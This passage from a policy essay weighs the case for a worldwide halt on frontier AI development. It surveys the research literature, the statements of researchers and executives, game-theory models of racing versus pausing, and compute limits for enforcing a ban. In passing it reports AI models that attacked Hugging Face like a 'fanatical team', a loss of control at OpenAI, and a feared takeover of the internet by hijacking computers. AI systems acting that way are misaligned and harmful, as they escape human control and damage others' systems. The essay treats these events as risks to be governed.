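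He may have changed his mind since 2020, but the two positions are compatible. A halt in 2020 would have stopped work that he and Critch thought was not yet dangerous, and he called for one in 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. He was also speaking to a reporter, who wanted to know what governments should do, while the 2020 paper was a research agenda for readers who wanted to know what to study. In any case, someone who took the paper as a vote against a halt would have been badly wrong about what one of its two authors later wanted.

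### Other texts that stop short

The argument in Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, seems at first to lead straight to a halt. They write that existential risks threaten permanent failure and so "cannot be tolerated even once". They measure reliability in nines. If a system works safely with probability p, it has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines of reliability, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If catastrophes happen at random and at a constant rate, each further nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. A yearly risk of 1% gives it about 100 years, for example, and a yearly risk of 0.1% gives it about 1,000.

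Hendrycks and Mazeika also say that no real system can reach zero risk. From this and their previous point, they conclude that researchers should keep making systems more reliable, for example by going from 99.9% to 99.99%. A reader who accepts both points might instead decide that nobody should build a system capable of causing extinction.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for improving the balance between safety and capabilities. Work that makes a model safer by some measure often makes it more capable too. For example, an image classifier that gets more accurate also tends to get better at detecting pictures unlike any in its training data. Since greater capability can either help or harm safety, such work may not make people any safer overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to measure both effects and to prefer methods that improve safety while leaving general capability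 about the same. Under this proposal, other researchers would go on making models more capable.

They give two reasons for not opposing capabilities research. One is that humanity will eventually need more capable AI to reach its full potential. This counts against a permanent ban but hardly against a pause, since a need that far off leaves plenty of time. The other is that setting safety researchers against capabilities researchers would be counterproductive, because the two groups should work together as security engineers do with other programmers. This advice is about winning cooperation, and it could be good even if a halt were the right policy.

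*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, covers proposals that range from regulating research to confining an AI system so that it cannot act on the world. It also considers relinquishing the technology, as Joy had urged in 2000, but rejects this as unworkable. Sotala and Yampolskiy knew of no comparable general-purpose technology that people had given up for good, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect AI to be an exception. Yampolskiy's reason was clearly not that he thought AI was safe, as he now puts the risk at 99.9%. Their objection is weaker against a pause, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI for good.

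The *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition came out in January 2025, makes no policy recommendations. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit in Britain to assess the evidence, and about 100 experts contributed. Because the report does not recommend any policy, including licences or taxes, the lack of a proposal for a halt does not show whether its contributors favour one. Nine months after the first full edition, Bengio, who chaired the report, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

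People who work at AI companies have also stopped short of proposing a halt. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI which automates its own research might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that the world "may need the option to buy time". *Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to use them yet.

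The signatories' stated reason was that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Some of them wanted more than the joint text requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, commented that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive, and that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. A text that more than a thousand people can sign has to leave out whatever a large share of them would refuse, so it is a poor guide to what the signatories who want the strongest measures would support.

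### Authors who do propose one

In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed prohibiting some research outright as part of an international agreement against superintelligence. They grant that bans are "not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", but make an exception for superintelligence because they consider it "uniquely dangerous". They list their plan's drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI and some risk of authoritarian rule.

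Scher and colleagues expect alignment to fail on the present course, but their case for a halt doesn't depend on that. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because societies already take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Many researchers who never mention a halt would accept an estimate near 10%. Scher and colleagues propose one partly because they work on policy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and people read a policy paper for its recommendations.

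They also admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but they drafted it so that it would be ready if leaders came to want it. Hendrycks and Mazeika had applied the same reasoning to safety methods, quoting the economist Milton Friedman's remark that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around". The reasoning applies equally well to halts. If researchers write about a halt only once it is popular, governments that suddenly want one will have to improvise.

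### What each reason counts against

Five reasons come up again and again, and most of them are no objection to a halt.

| Reason for not proposing a halt | Who gives it | If the reason is good, it counts against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It lies outside the paper's scope or the author's expertise | Authors, including Critch and Krueger | Proposing a halt in that paper |
| It would cost the author the field's trust | Authors in part, including Hendrycks and Mazeika; otherwise other people | Proposing a halt in that paper, or in public at all |
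| A halt is impossible | Authors, including Sotala and Yampolskiy | A halt |
| Careful researchers should stay at the front | Some company staff | One company stopping alone |
| The author's career or money depends on AI | Mostly other people | Neither, but it makes the author's silence less informative |

Papers by AI researchers often have a good reason not to discuss a halt, which is that much of the subject is outside their scope. A specialist in machine learning has no special knowledge of treaties or data centre inspections, and a paper on image classifiers does not need to cover foreign policy. But scope does not justify leaving out everything relevant to a halt. Premise 2 of the argument for a halt concerns whether safety work will be ready before dangerous systems exist, and this is the part of the argument these researchers know most about. They can report that nobody knows how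 to make a certain kind of system safe, and leave others to decide what should be done about it.

The worry about trust also has some basis. Critch and Krueger warn that repeated false alarms about extinction could make people stop listening, that the subject could become partisan, as climate change has in the United States, and that readers could dismiss it as science fiction. They cite research arguing that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. They describe these problems as a danger to public judgement and want someone to investigate whether AI researchers feel free to say what they think, but they do not say that such concerns held them back.

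In 2022 a paper that told capabilities researchers to stop would probably have lost the readers whose habits Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped to change. Speaking about extinction has since become less risky for researchers. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's resignation that September, and says the chief executives' own calls for a slowdown added to it. A researcher who says that AI might kill everyone is now repeating what the heads of the largest companies have signed. A halt still goes well beyond what those executives want, so asking for one is probably still riskier than warning of extinction.

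Of the five reasons, only the claim that a halt is impossible is an objection to a halt itself, because it in effect contradicts premise 6. The claim is also partly self-fulfilling. Whether governments can agree on a halt depends on how many people want one, and a government has less reason to try if it hears no experts ask for it. Some obstacles don't depend on support, however. If a country could hide a training run from inspectors, it could do so no matter how many papers called for a halt. Authors who say a halt is impossible should specify which kind of obstacle they mean.

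### Staying at the front

Some staff think that the most careful people should build the most powerful AI, because otherwise less careful people will. In an online debate about the morality of working at AI companies, an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities took this view. The employee believed that the work reduced existential risk on balance, and put the chance that this was a horrible mistake at around 25%. Whether that is a good bet depends on the stakes on each side. If the work reduces risk by b when the employee is right and adds h when the employee is wrong, it helps on average only if

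0.75 × b > 0.25 × h

that is, if the harm from being wrong is less than three times the benefit of being right. The 25% alone cannot settle that.

Hendrycks and Mazeika were sceptical of this reasoning. They thought it highly doubtful that a well-meaning team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field, and they doubted that racing ahead would reduce risk more than putting the same resources into safety research. Competition may also shrink the careful company's advantage. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

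Even if this reasoning is right, it applies only to a company that stops while the others carry on. If every company stopped, the careful ones would not need to stay at the front. It is therefore consistent for a researcher to work at a frontier company and argue for a worldwide halt, as Gao comes close to doing.

### Conflicts of interest

Employees of AI companies often hold shares, which a halt would probably make less valuable. That gives them a motive to believe a halt is unnecessary or hopeless. Coxon gave up shares when he resigned, but most of his colleagues stayed.

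Money cannot fully explain why these papers do not propose a halt. Critch, Krueger, Hendrycks and Mazeika all listed university affiliations on the papers discussed here, and none of them proposed a halt in those papers. But academics have their own interests, since a halt might close off the subject in which they have spent years becoming expert and the jobs for which they train their students.

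Bengio describes the effect in himself in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter of 8 October 2026 to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admits that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings. He could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time, which he calls "motivated reasoning" that let him keep doing work he loved. The conflict became too much for him only when ChatGPT was released.

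His account is better evidence than a critic's suspicion because he is admitting a fault of his own. But it is one man's memory of his motives, and it cannot show how common the fault is. A motive for holding a belief also doesn't make the belief false. A shareholder who says that China would ignore a halt may be right, and studying China's likely behaviour is the way to find out.

Interests can also encourage alarm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute depends on donations from people who fear extinction, and some foundations pay specifically for research on AI risk. The July statement shows how hard it is to infer motives from a text. An employee might ask the government for tools that bind everyone because they sincerely feared a loss of control and knew that no company would stop alone, or because they wanted to look responsible at no immediate cost to the company.

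### What silence does to the debate

Supporters of a halt also complain that when researchers who favour one keep quiet, each of them sees hardly anybody in the field asking for a halt, concludes that the position must be eccentric, and becomes less willing to speak.

Suppose 60 out of 100 researchers favour a halt, but each will say so only after 20 colleagues have. Nobody goes first, so the field looks unanimously opposed even though most of it favours a halt. If 20 of them speak out on the same day, the other 40 will follow. A joint statement can achieve this, because the organisers collect the names before publishing any. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. He said it helps to establish common knowledge, which means that people know something and also know that the others know it.

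The events of September 2026 are consistent with this. People had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Benton had planned to explain his own departure later, but writes that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away.

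There is also some direct evidence that the literature understates support. In the survey reported that November, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development, a far higher share than their papers suggest. But the figure combines those who want to slow down with those who want to stop, so it does not show that a majority wants a halt.

How much a reader can infer from a paper that doesn't propose a halt depends on how often supporters of a halt would propose one in a paper of that kind. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the reader initially thinks an author is equally likely to favour or oppose a halt. If supporters would propose one in only 5% of their technical papers, a technical paper that doesn't mention it lowers the chance that its author is a supporter from 50% to about 49%. If they would propose one in 80% of their papers on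 international AI policy, the same omission in a policy paper lowers the chance to about 17%. Papers like those of 2020 and 2022 are therefore almost no evidence of whether their authors would support a halt, while a policy paper that compares the options and leaves it out is much stronger evidence that its author would not.

The argument that researchers silently favor a halt is easy to abuse, because anyone with an unpopular opinion can claim that experts secretly share it. Measuring how many researchers privately support a halt would require anonymous surveys with separate questions about slowing and stopping research.

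Calling for a halt too early can also weaken later calls. Developers have trained many models more powerful than GPT-4 since the open letter of 2023 called for a pause, and humanity has not gone extinct. The letter did not predict that the next model would be fatal, but sceptics can still treat it as a false alarm, and some people will take the next call for a halt less seriously as a result. A researcher who expects to need the public's attention in two years might reasonably wait until then, but one who expects superintelligence within two years cannot wait that long.

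### Whether to leave

In his letter, Bengio asks researchers to speak up, and he also wants employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If their pay and their love of the work are distorting their judgement, leaving would at least remove the influence of the pay.

Moving to a university, as Bengio advises, might not remove the second. Bengio was a university professor when he believed what he needed to believe, so a researcher who followed his advice could go on reasoning in the same way.

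A more practical objection is that the companies would carry on with less careful staff. OpenAI's staff needed access to unreleased models to run the honeypot tests, for example. Bengio's own nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to design an AI that makes honest predictions and could be safer than today's systems. Critics doubt that it can keep up, because frontier models advance quickly and are expensive to match. Most people who took his advice would face the same difficulty.

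The objection is much weaker for people who work on capabilities. A capabilities researcher who believes that the work endangers everyone can take skill away from it by leaving, although the company may find a replacement. In the online debate, critics said AI companies were worse than the tobacco industry, which kills about 8 million people a year, a thousandth of the number that superintelligence might kill. The Anthropic employee replied that most AI staff do not believe they are doing such harm, and that most people in their place would also fail to examine the arguments. But the employee accepted that it was fair to accuse many of them of negligence or wilful ignorance. Another participant answered that most people's jobs do not give them so much influence over everyone else, and that those who seek such power have a duty to use it well.

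Benton left but continued the work at METR, whose evaluators have some access to the strongest models without a financial stake in their success. Few such jobs exist, however, and the access lasts only as long as the companies allow it.

Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and publicly put the risk of extinction above 10%. This gave legislators an estimate from someone who works with the models, which they would not have had if he had kept quiet or had resigned a few years earlier. The estimate does not show what he thinks they should do about the risk. A researcher who believes that all companies should stop together can say so while working at one of them. If the company punishes people for saying it, outsiders will have reason to give less weight to the silence of other researchers.

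## Whether rivals would carry on

Perhaps the most common objection to a halt is that only careful developers would obey it. Careless ones would then build the dangerous system first, and the risk of extinction might be higher than if nobody had stopped.

An invented example shows what the objection depends on. Suppose that a careful company's system would carry a 5% risk of killing everyone and a careless company's system a 20% risk, and that the careful company has a 60% chance of finishing first. If both carry on, and only the first system matters, the risk is

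0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%

If the careful company stops, the risk rises to 20%, unless the careless one puts more effort into safety once it no longer has a competitor.

But the company that finishes second may build its system anyway. If both companies build their systems, and neither system protects people from the other, the risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24%, and the careful company would lower it to 20% by stopping. So the objection works only if the careful company's AI can protect people from the careless company's AI or prevent it from being built. Amodei counts well-directed AI among the best tools for defending people against AI that others build carelessly, but nobody knows whether such a defence would work against superintelligence.

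### One company, one country or everyone

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu writes low-level code for AI systems and expects AI to match him at it within a year. He reasons that if he alone slacked off or sabotaged his company's training, other companies' models would still end his career, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

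A leading company has more influence than Liu, since its rivals copy its methods and hurry to keep up with it, but it still can't stop them. Similarly, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) argues that if a single major developer breaks an agreement among companies, almost as much risk remains.

A country that stops alone can rely on its lead for a while. If American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and stop, China catches up in six months. If the American companies work at half speed instead, China catches up in a year. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

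The lead might last longer than this suggests. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. If Chinese progress depends partly on American models, an American halt would slow China too.

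If every capable developer stopped, no capable rival would be left to carry on. The only remaining objections are that some developers might not agree to stop, or might cheat without the others noticing.

### When racing pays

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose that countries A and B can each race to superintelligence or stop. If humanity survives the race, the winner gets 10 points and the loser gets none. If both stop, each gets 5. If one races alone, the chance of extinction is 15%. If both race, each is equally likely to win, but haste raises the chance of extinction to 20%.

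Suppose first that leaders consider extinction as bad as winning is good, and so count it as a loss of 10 points. A country that races alone then expects 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 7 points. In each cell below, A's points come before B's.

| Extinction costs 10 | B stops | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stops | 5, 5 | −1.5, 7 |
| A races | 7, −1.5 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 7 rather than 5 if B stops and 2 rather than −1.5 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 5 if both stopped. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to stop is worth little without enforcement, because each side gains by breaking it.

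Now suppose that leaders regard extinction as a loss of 40 points and nothing else changes.

| Extinction costs 40 | B stops | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stops | 5, 5 | −6, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, −6 | −4, −4 |

A would rather do whatever B does, whether that is stopping or racing. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to stop if the other will, and the obstacle is mistrust. With these numbers, A should stop if it is more than about 44% confident that B will. If extinction counts as a loss of more than 80 points, A should stop even when B races, because joining in would only add to the danger.

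The game can change even if governments remain just as selfish, provided they think extinction is bad enough and likely enough. A leader who put the risk of racing alone at 1% would expect 9.5 points from it, even if extinction counted as a loss of 40, and would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. People who say that competition makes a race inevitable are therefore also making a claim about how bad and how likely leaders think extinction is.

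### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe has to look before a self-interested state will pause. Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but anyone can check the algebra. In the model, two states compete, and each either races or pauses.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
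| --- | --- | --- |
| Δ | The front-runner's lead in capability | 0 if the states are level |
| σ | Technological uncertainty | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| W | The winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all) | 1 or 0.7 |
| s | The chance that the winner's system is safe | 0.85 if it raced, 1 if it paused |
| C | How bad a catastrophe is, as a multiple of the value of winning safely | The quantity to solve for |

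A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely. In a catastrophe, both states get −C. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only one races, it gains a speed advantage of B = (1 − s)/σ.

Let P be a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. Comparing its expected payoffs gives two conditions. It will join a pause that its rival is keeping if

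C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and it will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For two level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first condition comes to (1/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. The formulas give these thresholds in other cases:

| Case | Joins a pause if C is above | Pauses even if the rival races if C is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
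| Level, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level, winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Front-runner with an 88% chance of winning, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Any value | 1.4 |
| Its rival, with a 12% chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, called Trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which is called Safe Harmony. In the last two rows, a fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs when C is between 1.4 and 3.6. The front-runner pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the country behind races because it sees a chance to take the lead.

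A threshold of 1.6 is surprisingly low. A government that thought losing control was twice as bad as winning is good would want a joint pause, even in a contest where the loser gets nothing. But the result depends heavily on how the model treats a pause. Under its assumptions, a state that pauses stays in the contest, and one of the two still gets superintelligence, with no risk. A real halt might end with the system nearly as dangerous as before, which would remove much of the reason for pausing.

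The model also assumes that faster development is more dangerous. A state that accepts a 15% risk gains 0.15 in capability over a rival that pauses, while one that accepts a 1% risk gains only 0.01. If accepting a 1% risk gave a state as much speed as accepting a 15% risk, the threshold in the first row would rise from 1.6 to about 38. The 15% figure comes from surveys of researchers, and the survey questions included disasters short of extinction. The model has both governments believe this estimate, so it doesn't describe a government that trusts Yann LeCun, who dismisses the extinction risk, over Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of it.

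Other simplifications matter less, or could shift the result either way. In Roussel and colleagues' formula one state always wins, so σ measures how easily luck can overturn a lead, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. They admit that the contest in their model happens only once and ends as soon as somebody wins, and that a president facing an election may not act in the nation's long-term interest. They expect that more competitors would make a moratorium less stable.

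Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite public warnings since 2023, polls, and the safety institutes that governments have set up. This evidence supports the claim that the perceived cost is rising, but it doesn't show what value the leaders in Washington and Beijing assign to C. They concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present.

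### What rivals know about each other

Their model builds on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution. The team with the highest score builds the system, which is safer the more precautions that team took.

"Racing to the Precipice" finds, oddly, that teams take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, a system's chance of being safe equals its builder's precautions, and each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose precautions of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can take precautions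 only as large as its lead, because otherwise the other team could cut its own precautions and overtake it. The leader therefore takes almost no precautions when the teams are nearly equal. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the average risk is 67%.

Some people hope that openness will calm a race, but unless the rivals have agreed to restrict or halt research, publishing how far each has got may frighten both into going faster. Under an agreement, each side needs to know that the other is complying, but it doesn't need to know how good the other's models are.

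### The autumn of 2026

Amodei proposed something less than a halt on 12 September 2026. In the first pacing essay he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical team. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet by hijacking computers across it. His plan had three steps:

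1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

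Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed that companies need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. That evening Hassabis said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

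Most of the problem was that the details were unsettled. Three days later, Leicht and Singer pointed out that the industry still had to decide whether a slower pace meant a limit on capabilities, on compute, or on the share of resources that goes into new systems. Until it did, four executives could all endorse pacing while each had a different speed in mind.

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without the government. He wrote that if they didn't want anyone to build superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it themselves (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He accused them of wanting competition law suspended so they could form a cartel, and of wanting an approval process to replace product liability. He added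 that if they didn't slow down voluntarily, people would know that this was a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season trick.

Sacks is right that nothing stops a company from slowing its own work, and OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer without anyone's permission. His reply is weaker on agreements between companies, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products. Leicht and Singer note that some people think the president could use that law against a joint slowdown. If Sacks is sure that such an agreement is lawful, the government could easily say so in writing. Liability isn't much of a substitute either, because it works by making companies pay for the harm they cause, and no one could sue them after an extinction.

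Trump was hostile at first. He played down calls for his administration to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that two days after the first essay, Trump called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied the same day that all parties should work together on AI, and that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", because he also wanted America to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

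Both governments then made a little progress. After Xi Jinping's state visit that month, Amodei praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes in *What's In A Name?*. Amodei says the accord's proposals on evaluators are similar to his own. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow a month later. None of these deadlines limits how fast a company may develop AI.

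### What has slowed

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei calls for a law with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development generally. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

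The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A regulator could lengthen the wait. This would directly slow the feedback loop in which each generation of models helps build the next. Ordinary research with older models would continue, so the total delay would be less than the sum of the waiting periods.

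Anthropic's 14-day wait is an experiment of this kind. The company has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures would provide.

| Measure | Status | Median estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days, in force from January 2027 | Proposed as law | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
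| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout the acceleration | Adopted by Anthropic as an experiment | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Pretraining six weeks late | Adopted by Anthropic for one model | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The estimates have wide margins of error, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. Häggström illustrates the same problem by supposing that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models would reach dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and less if anyone did useful work in the meantime.

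Very little has slowed. OpenAI's summer pauses came before the essays, and although it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it did not end work on the model's successors. Anthropic's measures would give the world days or weeks of extra time. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which shows that a company can take a small step alone without obvious punishment from investors. The rise is weak evidence about what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

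If the executives meant what they said, the two essays also fit the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma, because each executive would apparently accept a slower pace if the others did. But the only firm commitment Anthropic made in September was on evaluators, and a company that secretly preferred to race could have made the same commitment.

### Whether it matters who builds it

Supporters of a halt often reply that no one benefits from being first to build a system that can't be controlled. If the system kills everyone, it makes no difference whether an American or a Chinese company trained it.

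This reply is stronger the more likely builders are to lose control, so Yudkowsky can use it but Amodei can't. If builders would lose control nine times out of ten, winning changes the outcome in only one case in ten, and a country would be foolish to run much extra risk for it. If they would lose control one time in ten, as someone who shares Hubinger's estimate might think, then nine times out of ten the winner has a powerful tool that does what the winner wants, and it matters a great deal who wins.

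In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how large the lead would be, in which capabilities, and how long it would last. A slightly better model doesn't win a war by itself, because factories, energy, minerals and allies also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States would still control it. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, this is an argument for a smaller W, and if W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for a joint pause falls by half.

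The objection also assumes that one's own side is the careful one. The worst publicly known loss of control in 2026 happened at OpenAI, and Amodei says that similar, less severe incidents have occurred at Anthropic. Someone in Beijing could cite both as reasons for China to develop advanced AI first. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it.

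A careful company may also become less careful while it races. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works better from the front and that being in front accelerates the field, but he says it also works to some extent from behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a reason to race to the top without also racing for the lead, though he considers Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. If a company can set an example from second place, it needs another reason to keep up with the leader.

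### Whether China would agree

There is some evidence that China would refuse a moratorium. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues note that critics of a moratorium cite this plan. Beijing rejected the September proposals within days.

But the offer Beijing rejected would have required China to slow down and stay behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the chips it needs. By Roussel and colleagues' figures, a state with an 88% chance of winning will join a pause at any value of C, while the state behind will join only if C is at least 3.6. Restrictions on chips widen the gap, which makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing.

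Amodei's dilemma is that export controls also give democracies time to slow down on their own. In a paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic credits the controls with helping to preserve a substantial American lead in compute. Mowshowitz supports three bills to tighten them. The more the United States relies on its lead for safety, the less reason it gives China to help preserve that lead. The United States could instead offer to relax the controls as part of a deal, but it would then have less protection if the deal failed.

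Other signs are more encouraging. China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Xi has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants a system for managing AI's security risks to be developed faster. Leicht and Singer think that Beijing's answer probably reflected its quarrel with Washington and might change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. None of these signs shows that China is willing to halt. Before the U.S. and Chinese governments' September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them at least to discuss slowing down and to agree on which safety problems are urgent.

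The claim that China would never agree to a halt is hard to test while the American government doesn't want one either. Lifland proposes testing it by having the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. The United States would lose part of its lead if China refused, so the length of that lead and how quickly the refusal became clear would matter a great deal.

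## What it would take to enforce a ban on research

If the United States and China agreed to a halt, each would need a way to catch the other cheating. The most detailed plan for this is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They describe its numbers as best guesses that experts and negotiators would have to revise.

### Limits on training and chips

The draft prohibits superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so the working rules limit compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform during training.

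| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing |
| Fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |

Developers had already passed the limit of 10²⁴ operations before Scher and colleagues proposed it. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Under the agreement, people could keep using these models but could not train them much further. Before a training run that needs approval, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement's technical body could pause the run if the model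 showed worrying abilities. It could also permit larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

A limit on training works only if inspectors know where the chips are. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and would then update the register every 90 days.

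Running efficiently, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. To reach the level at which monitoring starts, they would need

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

and to reach the prohibited level they would need two years. So a hobbyist could run small experiments on unregistered chips but would find it impractical to train a prohibited model.

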